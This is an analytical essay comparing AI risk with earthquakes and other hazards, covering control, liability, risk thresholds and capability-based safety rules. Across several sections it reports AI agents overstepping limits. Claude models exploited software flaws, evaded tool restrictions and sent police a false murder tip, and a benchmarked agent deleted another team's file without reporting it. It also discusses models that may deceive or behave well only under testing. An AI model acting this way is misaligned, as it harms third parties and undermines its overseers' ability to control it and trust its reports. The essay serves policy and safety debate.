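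Benthall considered Cal Newport's description of a dangerous AI agent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) explains that an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of software developers use agents without much trouble. Newport objects to one narrow kind, which has hacking tools, a model without its usual safeguards, few checks on its actions and days to run unsupervised. He thinks companies could stop building such agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue. A day later, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) called the harms from such agents "entirely avoidable".

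But Newport also calls these agents unpredictable. He thinks people control whether such an agent exists, rather than each thing it does. He adds that the companies seem incapable of reforming themselves, and he wants outsiders to intervene.

Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He fears people who use AI to hurt other people more than he fears AI itself. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it didn't, people could fight back with comparably powerful AI systems. His argument doesn't depend on people being able to switch AI off. The Internet Governance Project says that no machine values anything. If that is right, Franzen loses his main reason for confidence, although both would still advise governments to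 watch people.

### A machine that does what its owner asked

People build AI systems, but they specify less of the result than bridge builders do. Developers choose the training data, procedure and tools, but as with the scan-reading program, they don't write the rules the finished model follows. According to METR, AI also does a growing share of Anthropic's research. People still decide to start the training and pay for the electricity.

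The claim that a machine can't act against its program depends on what "program" means. The word can mean either the code or what the owner wanted the code to achieve, and a machine can follow the code while defeating the owner's purpose.

LeCun seems to have overlooked this in 2016, when he wrote on Facebook that a system could take over the world only if somebody had designed it to be malevolent and unstoppable. He said that would take many stupid mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, answered that he knew of nobody worried about malevolence. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the rest to extreme values. People may care a great deal about those other variables.

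Suppose a program controls the heating in an office with ten rooms, and its owner tells it to keep the average temperature at 20°C as cheaply as possible. Unheated rooms stay at 17°C. Each extra degree costs €1 a day in nine of the rooms and €0.50 in the tenth, which has better insulation. Keeping every room at 20°C costs €28.50 a day. Heating the tenth room to 47°C and leaving the others unheated produces the same average for €15, so the program does that. The program isn't alive and has followed its instructions exactly, but it has made the tenth room too hot to work in.

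The owner of the office can turn the heating off. Russell worries more about a highly capable system with internet access, which could do something irreversible before anybody intervened. That worry depends on further assumptions about what the system can do and how closely people watch it.

### An off switch that nobody used

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models did things nobody wanted. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact".

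Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a police tip form. The model used it to send a tip saying that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

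The model submitted the tip on 18 July 2026. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

Anthropic could have switched the model off at any time, but this didn't help on 18 July because the test was automated and the tip had been sent before anybody could object. An off switch prevents harm only if somebody notices the problem in time. To take invented figures, if an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one in 1,000 is harmful, and people read its records once a week, they will find 70 harmful actions that have already happened. A filter that blocks nine out of ten harmful actions beforehand would leave seven. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter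 of this kind, which blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's response to the incident supports the argument from control better than the incident does. The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour, and it is changing how it trains its models.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

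Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, shows how much these rates can vary. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and did not report it.

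| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A critic of the argument from control can point out that none of these rates is zero, even though customers presumably don't want agents that delete other people's files. At a rate of 0.8%, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would still have about eight cases of cheating daily.

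A defender can point to the same table, where the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest and Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. If cheating were like an earthquake, the choice of developer or model would make no difference. CyberScoop reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no link between how capable a model is and how readily it cheats, and that they suspect the cause is the techniques developers use in training. Developers choose those techniques, even if nobody intended the models to cheat.

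Both are right, because they mean different things by control. OpenAI can't predict which run of GPT-6.2 Astra will go wrong, but it has evidently done something that makes cheating rare, which nobody can do for earthquakes. Developers can also act on a bad result before release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved a model that didn't meet its safety standards.

Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and agents at work may face more or fewer temptations to cheat, so the figures don't predict how often they will do so.

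### Earthquake deaths trace back to choices too

Even if harm from AI traces back to human choices, that doesn't separate AI from earthquakes. In a 1976 *Nature* paper, *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters*, the disaster researchers Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner observed that disasters had become more frequent over the previous decades, although there was no sign that the Earth or its climate had changed enough to explain it. They concluded that people had become more vulnerable, especially in poor countries, and that planners should treat this vulnerability as the real cause of disasters.

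In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people by most estimates. The next month, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 500 people. Part of the difference in deaths was luck, since the Haitian earthquake struck close to the capital and the Chilean one began offshore. But Chile had also enforced strict building codes for decades, while Haiti had no effective code.

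Many disaster researchers now avoid the phrase "natural disaster" for this reason, and speak of natural hazards that people turn into disasters. The criticism has limits, since an asteroid three kilometres across would devastate any society, however well it built its houses. But in most earthquakes and floods, people die partly because of decisions about where to build or what to spend.

The harm from nearly every deadly earthquake traces back to human choices, so the role of human choices doesn't distinguish AI from natural hazards. The useful difference is that an AI developer and its customers also affect the hazard itself, while the landlord and tenants of a brick apartment block can't affect an earthquake.

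Tracing a disaster to "people" also doesn't show which people are responsible. The tenants of the block chose to live there, perhaps because they could afford nothing else, while the landlord chose not to brace it. O'Keefe and his colleagues wanted to draw attention to the economic conditions that leave people in such homes, not to tell the tenants that they should have moved.

### When every company can stop but none controls the total

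The last step, from human choices to human conduct, has another problem. Each developer may be able to stop its own work while none can stop the industry. The Internet Governance Project supplies the distinction needed to see this, although it draws a more reassuring conclusion. It describes three kinds of control:

- A person or machine adjusts its behaviour to serve a purpose, as a guided missile does when it homes in on a target.
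- Many people pursue their own purposes and, without anyone directing them, produce prices, laws and industries that guide what everybody does.
- A government or another collective body intervenes to change the overall result.

An off switch belongs to the first kind. The pace at which companies collectively develop AI belongs to the second, which the group says is "not in the direct control of any one of us". Every machine has an off switch, but that doesn't mean anyone can stop the industry.

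Suppose, again with invented figures, that two companies, Alpha and Beta, are each deciding whether to release an AI agent. Each release would add a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the public €200 billion, so the expected loss from each release is €2 billion.

| | Beta holds back | Beta releases |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha holds back | Each earns €5 billion | Alpha earns €1 billion, Beta €8 billion |
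| Alpha releases | Alpha earns €8 billion, Beta €1 billion | Each earns €4 billion |

Alpha and Beta each earn €3 billion more by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release if they care only about profit. Each then earns €1 billion less than if neither had released, and the public bears an expected loss of €4 billion. Neither company wanted this result, although both could have held back.

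People inside the industry describe something similar. Newport reports that when the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said it and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Franzen reports that days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing development. Amodei could slow his own company without anyone else's agreement. His appeal makes more sense if he thinks slowing down alone would harm Anthropic greatly or achieve little.

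Newport would reject the figures in the table. He says the companies are acting "outside market interest" and that dropping the most dangerous agents would cost them almost nothing. He thinks they continue because they believe they are about to create a superhuman intelligence. If he is right about the cost, public pressure or a boycott could persuade one company to stop, whatever its rivals did. If he is wrong, the companies would need a law or an agreement they could trust each other to keep.

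The Internet Governance Project is fairly hopeful about laws and treaties, and points out that governments have used them to keep nuclear weapons under control. It also admits that policymakers have imperfect knowledge and interests of their own.

The argument from control also rests on the false assumption that methods for natural hazards never apply to human conduct. Between 1,700 and 1,800 people died on the roads of Great Britain every year from 2012 to 2019. Drivers' choices contributed to nearly all of those deaths, but nobody chose the total, and anyone could have predicted it fairly well from the year before. In 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, it fell to about 1,460. Counting past events can therefore work for human conduct as long as people keep behaving in much the same way. AI companies rarely do this, which is a better objection to hazard curves for AI than the fact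 that people are involved.

### Four meanings of intention

People who say that AI differs from an earthquake because of human intentions may mean several things. They may mean that somebody wants the harm, foresees a risk of it and goes ahead anyway, or fails to take reasonable care. Or they may mean that people intended to build and use the system, but nobody intended what it did.

**Intended harm.** In 2020, drones that used AI attacked soldiers in Libya's civil war. According to a UN report cited by the Internet Governance Project, the operators had programmed them to attack without a data connection. Nobody needed to approve each attack, but people chose what kind of target the drones would look for. The project concludes that the people who programmed and deployed such weapons remain responsible even when the weapons kill an unintended target.

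Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was trying its best. Newport is appalled that Anthropic continues to develop AI anyway. An AI developer would be accepting this risk on behalf of everybody else, whereas a family that builds a house on a flood plain accepts a risk mostly to itself.

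**Negligence.** *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The company said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Whether this counts as negligence depends on what checks a careful company would have made. Newport calls OpenAI both reckless and negligent in a similar case, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. He compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. Recklessness and negligence are different faults, and which one applies depends on whether OpenAI's staff saw the danger and went ahead or failed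 to think of it.

The false murder tip is an example of behaviour that nobody intended. Nobody at Anthropic wanted to mislead the police, and there is no sign that anybody expected the model to do it.

| Kind | What changes how often it happens | Nearest equivalent among disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm | Attackers' aims, and the defences they see | None, since no fault picks its victims |
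| Accepted risk | Profit, competition, beliefs and law | Building on a flood plain |
| Negligence | Inspections, training and liability | Leaving the steel out of a wall |
| Behaviour nobody intended | How developers train and restrict the model | The earthquake itself, in part |

AI behaviour resembles an earthquake, rather than something people do about one, only when nobody intended it. A tester can estimate how often such behaviour occurs by running the model many times, as Gray Swan does, without guessing anyone's motives. But the resemblance is weaker than it looks. Anthropic says that most of the behaviour it reported was "persistence", in which Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. An earthquake doesn't adapt to a steel brace, but an agent that works around restrictions may defeat a safeguard much as an intelligent adversary would, even though neither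 the developer nor the user wants any harm. An assessor who classed the agent as a natural hazard because nobody had bad intentions would then overestimate how much the safeguard helps.

A single case can also belong to more than one kind. The false tip was unintended, but Anthropic also sent a model to random live web pages without telling it to leave forms alone. That instruction might have prevented the tip, but it might not have, since the models got around other restrictions. An investigator would therefore need to examine both the model's behaviour and its instructions, which lacked an easy precaution.

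### Whether to call it an accident

An online post called *Proposal* recommends describing the danger from AI that pursues the wrong goals as "accident risk", in the sense of an industrial accident with heavy machinery. The post argues that newcomers tend to assume that danger from AI means misuse, and that the word "accident" corrects them at once. Like the argument that compares AI to a dangerous text, this comparison avoids talk of malice, and it has the advantage of referring to something that people make and regulate. The post notes that a factory can't satisfy a safety inspector with good intentions, one expert's brilliant plan, or the excuse that workers in China might lose limbs too.

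One reader objected that the word implies accidents are departures from a safe normal course, whereas some people in AI safety expect disaster unless developers do something unusually difficult. Another thought that a conflict with a powerful system pursuing its own goals would be more like a war. This second objection depends on the system having stable goals, which heavy machinery does not have.

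The word "accident" suits the false tip better than it suits harm from a risk that developers knowingly accepted. If a company's staff believe that its work has a 10% chance of killing everybody and the company continues, few people would call those deaths an accident, just as few would say that a man who lost at Russian roulette died by accident.

### Words that hide who decided

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that describing AI as a person can hide the people responsible for it. The phrase "AI makes a decision" in a law blurs the difference between producing an output and deciding to use it. Brookings proposes keeping the verb "decide" for people and institutions, and using "classify", "score" or "rank" for software. It also wants laws to name everyone involved. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a rule could identify the contractor using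 a face-matching program, the developer that trained it, the training data and the threshold for a match.

Comparing AI to the weather also hides the people who make decisions about it. "AI will hit the job market like a storm" leaves out the managers who will decide whom to dismiss. Readers are less likely to ask who is behind AI when it is compared to a storm than to a person, because they know that someone hires and trains a person.

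Brookings' advice works well for an agency that buys software to check identities, but less well for the murder tip. "Claude lied to the police" treats the model as a person and leaves out the company, while "Anthropic lied to the police" is false. It would be accurate to write that Anthropic ran an unsupervised test on live websites, during which its model wrote and submitted a false statement that nobody at the company had approved. Leaving out what the model did would hide the behaviour that the developer most needs to correct.

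Even when people are held responsible for harm from AI, they may be the wrong people. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that companies pass responsibility to their users. For example, ChatGPT carries a small warning to check important information, and Character.ai, which offers AI companions, reminds users that they aren't talking to a real person. Maitra and colleagues accept that users have some duties, and mention lawyers who rightly faced penalties for citing false information from AI in court. But they argue that public attention is limited, and that blaming individuals can draw it away from remedies such as product recalls.

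Improving the product often prevents more harm than warning its users. Suppose ten million users each get one harmfully wrong answer a year. A warning that persuades one user in twenty to check would prevent 500,000 of those harms. A developer that halved the wrong answers would prevent five million, even if nobody read the warning. Bracing the brick block likewise protects the tenants whether or not they have practised what to do in an earthquake.

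### The "act of God" defence

In English law, an act of God is an event that results from natural causes without human intervention, and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen and guarded against. It matters most as a defence where someone would otherwise be liable without having been careless. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held a mill owner liable after his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, even though he had not been negligent, because people who keep something dangerous on their land do so at their own risk.

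Eight years later, the Court of Appeal allowed an exception in *Nichols v Marsland*. A landowner had dammed a stream to make ornamental lakes. The heaviest rain anybody there could remember burst the banks, and the flood carried away four bridges. The court accepted that this was an act of God, and the landowner didn't have to pay. In 1917 the House of Lords rejected the same defence. The town of Greenock in Scotland had altered the course of a stream to make a children's paddling pool, and after extraordinary rain the water overflowed and damaged railway property. The Lords reasoned that anybody who interferes with a stream must make sure the new channel carries off the water as well as the old one did, even in exceptional rain.

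An AI developer is in a worse position than Greenock, because the town did not cause the rain, while a chatbot's false statement or a deleted file has no natural cause. The defence might apply if an unprecedented solar storm disabled a data centre and a hospital lost its scan-reading program, though a court would probably ask why the hospital had no backup.

Losing the "act of God" defence doesn't make developers liable for everything, since in many cases the victim still has to prove carelessness. Developers could still argue that they couldn't have foreseen what a model did, but they may be able to foresee the kind of thing it will do without being able to predict the particular act. A tiger's keeper doesn't know whom it might bite, yet English law makes the keeper pay for the injury however careful they were. Newport similarly compares giving hacking tools to a long-running agent to strapping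 a weed trimmer to a dog.

The same distinction applies to real earthquakes. A builder in a mapped earthquake zone can't know when the ground will shake, but would have trouble convincing a court that shaking was unforeseeable. Published test results put AI developers in a similar position. A company that sells an agent after a test has shown it cheating in more than half of its runs can hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen the agent cheating a customer.

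## Building codes, induced earthquakes and the level of risk to accept

Few people could afford a house that no earthquake could bring down, so the people who write building codes have to decide what probability of collapse to accept. Anyone who assesses AI needs a similar limit, because knowing the probability of harm isn't enough to decide whether to go ahead with a model. But a developer can decline to release a model, whereas code writers can't prevent earthquakes.

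### Limits for buildings and aircraft

American building codes draw on ASCE 7, a standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers. According to ideCAD, a maker of structural design software, the 2016 edition sets design values for most of the country so that a standard building has a 1% chance of collapsing in an earthquake over 50 years, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. The brick block in the invented example, at 0.7%, would meet the target without any bracing. The standard is stricter for buildings that people depend on in an emergency. In the strongest shaking it covers, it allows an ordinary building a 10% chance of at least partial collapse, but a hospital only 2.5%.

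Other loads have a tighter limit. STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?*, an article about snow, gives the 2022 edition's target for ordinary buildings as 3 failures in 100,000 a year, about a seventh of the earthquake figure. This target covers failures in which a part bends before it breaks. Cost is a likelier reason for the looser earthquake limit than a general allowance for hazards that nobody chose, which would also apply to snow. A somewhat thicker beam will carry a rare snowfall, but making a whole building withstand the rarest shaking is expensive.

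Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collect limits from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. This limit applies per flight-hour and per fault, so it can't be compared directly with the limit for buildings. At the limit, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would have 3 such failures in a million years. If 100 different faults could each bring it down, and each just met the limit, the total risk would be 3 in 10,000 a year, slightly more than the limit for buildings.

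A passenger who spends 50 hours a year on that aircraft would face a yearly crash risk of 5 in a million. A tenant who is at home two thirds of the time would have a yearly chance of about 130 in a million of being inside when the building collapsed. Measured by the risk to one person, the earthquake limit is more than 25 times looser, so a company that wanted a loose limit for AI would have a reason to compare AI with earthquakes rather than aircraft.

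Comparing AI with earthquakes wouldn't justify that limit, because an AI developer, like an aircraft maker, can reduce the hazard itself. But testing can't demonstrate that software meets the aviation limit of a one-in-a-billion failure rate, and AI developers lack most of the other methods aircraft makers rely on.

Both limits also concern a single building or aircraft, so it makes little sense to apply them to AI without considering how many people could die. The superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction from AI, about 1 in 20,000 a year, would meet the earthquake limit of 1 in 5,000. Regulators often set a lower acceptable probability for accidents that kill more people, but they disagree about how low. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

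### Earthquakes that people cause

Some earthquakes have an operator, because human activity such as gas extraction or pumping fluid underground sets them off. These are called induced earthquakes. Verdon and Bommer (2020) observe in *Green, yellow, red, or out of the blue?* that engineers estimate the hazard from natural earthquakes and then strengthen buildings to withstand it, but for induced earthquakes they usually start from what the nearby buildings can withstand and limit the pumping to suit.

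In December 2006, a company working on a geothermal energy project pumped about 11,500 cubic metres of water into a five-kilometre-deep well under the Swiss city of Basel. The operators reduced the flow after a magnitude 2.7 tremor and stopped it after one of magnitude 2.5. A magnitude 3.4 tremor followed a few hours later. Swissinfo's *Geothermal project shakes Basel again* (2007) reported another of magnitude 3.1 a month after that, while the work was still suspended.

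The company's insurer paid about 7 million Swiss francs for damage. Baisch and Martin (2010), in *Seismic Risk Analysis of the Basel Geothermal (EGS) Project*, describe the study that the canton then commissioned. They modelled the faults, the shaking and the buildings within 12 kilometres, much as they would for a natural earthquake. If work continued, they expected up to 30 noticeable earthquakes during development, a largest magnitude of about 5, and 40 million francs of damage, with a 15% chance that the damage would exceed 600 million. They judged the risk of injury low but the damage to property unacceptable by Swiss criteria, and the project did not resume.

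Oklahoma had far more earthquakes. Oil wells there bring up about ten litres of salty water for every litre of oil, and companies disposed of much of that water in a deep layer of rock just above older, faulted rock. *Oklahoma's coordinated response to more than a decade of elevated seismicity* (Murray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) lists the number of earthquakes each year.

| Year | Earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more |
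|---|---|
| 1961 to 2008, average | About 2 |
| 2009 | 20 |
| 2015 | 901 |
| 2016 | 619 |
| 2018 | 195 |
| 2021 | 29 |

An analyst who extrapolated the record in 2008 would have expected about two earthquakes in 2015. There were 450 times as many. As with the data breaches in Japan, the analyst could not have predicted the jump from the old count, and needed to know the volume of water that companies would pump. One study that Murray and colleagues cite found that the pumping rate accounted for 91% of the variation in the earthquake rate 300 days later. Nobody has found a comparable relationship for AI, such as one between the number of agents in use and the number of serious accidents.

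State regulators made companies inject less wastewater and fill the bottoms of the deepest wells with cement. The Seismological Society of America's *Plugged Wells and Reduced Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma* (2024) reports a model in which the 2024 earthquake rate would have been about 4.4 times higher without the cement. Regulation was not the only cause of the decline. The society says that companies also produced less oil for economic reasons, although Murray and colleagues write that disposal fell by more than half while production kept rising. Three of the four earthquakes that reached magnitude 5 between 2009 and 2021 struck in 2016, after the total number of earthquakes had begun to fall.

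### Sixty years of gas in Groningen

The Groningen gas field in the Netherlands shows what can happen when the people who profit from a hazard also decide how much of it to allow. Extraction began in 1963. *Groningers before Gas* (2023), by the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, recounts that the operating company denied until 1993 that it was causing earthquakes. In August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 earthquake struck the village of Huizinge. Early the next year the mining regulator called for lower production, but extraction reached record levels that year.

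The government began reducing production in 2014. Extraction effectively stopped in October 2023, according to Euronews (2024), and the field closed permanently in April 2024. By early 2023 the committee had counted 1,594 earthquakes and more than 267,000 damage claims. The gas had earned the country about €363 billion, or roughly €1.4 million per claim.

The money from extraction went to the treasury and the oil companies, while the people who lived above the field were left with cracked walls and years of paperwork. A national cost-benefit analysis could still easily have supported more extraction. The committee concluded that decision-makers had structurally ignored the residents' interests. Some regulators guard against this by limiting the risk to any one person as well as the total risk. Koessler and colleagues find that many of them set the limit at a one-in-a-million chance of death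 per person per year. AI could likewise benefit most people while a few, such as pensioners robbed by fraudsters, bear much of the harm.

Earthquakes continued after the gas field closed. AFP's *Quake rocks Dutch gas extraction area* (2025) reported that a magnitude 3.4 earthquake, the region's third largest, struck near Zeerijp in November 2025. It produced the strongest ground movement yet measured in Groningen, according to the Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Brief van de minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2026), a letter from the Dutch climate minister to parliament. The minister expects earthquakes to become rarer but can't rule out more above magnitude 3.

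### Traffic light rules

Operators who pump fluid underground commonly follow a "traffic light" rule. They continue at green, while tremors stay small, pump more slowly or take other precautions at yellow, and stop at red. For a geothermal project in Helsinki, engineers set red at magnitude 2.1 and yellow at 1.2, or at 1.0 if any sensor also recorded the ground moving at a millimetre per second.

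Such a rule needs no forecast of the next earthquake, so operators can use it where nobody understands the rock well enough to calculate probabilities. But it assumes that tremors grow gradually and don't grow much after pumping stops. Verdon and Bommer tested both assumptions on earthquakes caused by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in the United States, Canada, Britain and China. In most cases the magnitude rose by less than two units from the preceding tremors. In a quarter of cases the largest tremor came after pumping had stopped, and it exceeded the earlier ones by up to 1.6 units. They conclude that the red light may have to be as much as two units below the magnitude the rule is meant to prevent.

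Under the Gutenberg–Richter law with b equal to 1, one in 100 of the tremors that reach the red light will be at least two magnitude units above it. With that two-unit margin, an operator who stops at the first red light therefore has about a 1% chance that the tremor that triggers the stop is itself the unwanted earthquake. With a one-unit margin, the chance is about 10%. Tremors after the stop add to both figures. A wide margin is expensive, though, because small tremors are so common that many projects will stop when no large earthquake was coming.

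Even stopping early, before more water is pumped underground, may not prevent a damaging earthquake. In November 2017 a magnitude 5.5 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea, injured dozens of people and forced more than 1,700 into emergency housing. Researchers blamed a geothermal project, and the geophysicist William Ellsworth said there was "no doubt" about it, according to Stanford News' *Lessons from Pohang*. The project had last pumped water underground two months before the earthquake, according to *An In-Depth Seismological Analysis Revealing a Causal Link*.

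### Rules that depend on what a model can do

AI developers have written similar rules based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with such thresholds by 2024.

| | Traffic light rule | Capability threshold |
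|---|---|---|
| What people measure | The size of tremors | Results of tests for dangerous abilities |
| What they do at the limit | Pump more slowly or stop | Add safeguards, delay the release or stop development |
| Why harm may still follow | Pressure remains in the rock | The tests missed an ability, or copies are already public |
| Who sets the limit | Often a regulator | Usually the developer |

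Both kinds of rule use a measurement in place of a probability that nobody can calculate. Unlike a tremor, which is a small case of the harm itself, a test result shows only that one condition for harm exists.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria from industries such as nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The low scores partly reflect how young the field is, and the reviewers graded written commitments, not what companies do. Many policies say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Under a similar rule, a driller would not have to stop when earthquakes reached the red-light level.

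Developers do sometimes hold back a model. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This is the best evidence so far that a developer's own tests can lead it to hold back a flagship product. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders can't tell how consistently it applies the standards.

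By contrast, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. A statement in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited this decision, according to The Next Web.

The case for dropping such a promise is that a company that pauses alone may lose its position without making the public much safer, as with the invented companies Alpha and Beta. A single oil company in Oklahoma would have had a similar problem, because its neighbours could have kept injecting wastewater into the same rock. Oklahoma solved this with a regulator that could give orders to all of them. Without a regulator, a company that will pause only if its rivals do has no fixed limit.

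Risk limits that depend on rivals can also rise over time. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to what competitors have released. If five companies in turn each release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, the fifth model will be 61% riskier than the riskiest one at the start.

### Whether small harms come first

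A traffic light is useful only if small tremors come before large ones. Whether AI gives that kind of warning depends on the harm.

Developers have had plenty of warning about agents that get around restrictions. The false murder tip and the deleted file were minor incidents, and developers could learn from both. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect such warnings to be typical. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

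This works if the flaw shows up in small tasks and the developer removes its cause. But unlike a fault, which can't suppress small tremors to keep the pumping going, a model might learn to behave well whenever it suspects a test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Stelling and colleagues are less confident. They warn that models might hide dangerous abilities, that abilities can improve unpredictably, and that some harms would be too large or permanent for anyone to learn from.

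Misuse may give few warnings too. A group that fails to make a biological weapon has no reason to report it. The police might find out, but the developer whose model the group used might not. For harms like this, developers have to rely on tests of the model instead of warnings like the small tremors that can precede a larger earthquake.

Developers would then need a safety margin, as drillers do. If a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80 and scores rise by at most 15 points between rounds of testing, the red light should be at 65. If progress doubles in speed and the testing schedule stays the same, the red light should move down to 50. Verdon and Bommer could estimate their margin from recorded earthquake sequences, but developers have no comparable record of how far dangerous abilities jump. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up also suggests that a margin set earlier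 may be too narrow.

### Limits stated as probabilities

A capability threshold doesn't show how much risk it allows. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies begin with a risk threshold, a level of risk above which an activity must stop or be made safer. For example, a company could set a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. In daily decisions it would rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

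In an invented example, a company decides that its model may add at most one successful biological attack per 1,000 years. It believes that five groups a year attempt one and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. If the model raised that chance to 0.3%, it would add one attack per 100 years, ten times the limit. The company could then release the model only with safeguards that kept at least nine in ten groups from getting its help. Without safeguards, it could accept a rise to at most 0.12%.

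The obvious objection is that nobody knows these numbers. If 50 groups a year make the attempt, the safeguards have to stop 99 in 100. Intelligence agencies may have some idea how many groups are trying, but the company probably doesn't. Koessler and colleagues agree that unreliable estimates are the main weakness of risk thresholds, and warn that a company with a product to sell will be tempted to produce a low estimate.

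They reply that, for now, a risk threshold should inform a decision but not determine it. Crossing one might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. Astronomers already use a threshold this way. An international network issues a warning when a sizeable asteroid has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In early 2025 the estimated chance for the asteroid YR4 reached about 2%, so astronomers kept observing it. The new measurements ruled out an impact before anyone had to decide whether a 2% chance justified launching a spacecraft.

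More measurements won't settle the probability of an AI catastrophe so neatly. But the stronger part of the reply is that a company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk. The safety of a capability threshold also depends on the unknown number of groups, because a threshold that is safe with five of them may be reckless with 50. Writing out the calculation shows which number matters most and who might know it. It also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide it had always considered that level acceptable.

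Developers have mostly not taken up the proposal. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define by a model's abilities instead of by probabilities. Stelling and colleagues later scored all 12 developers they assessed below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, but vague terms like these make a policy hard to violate.

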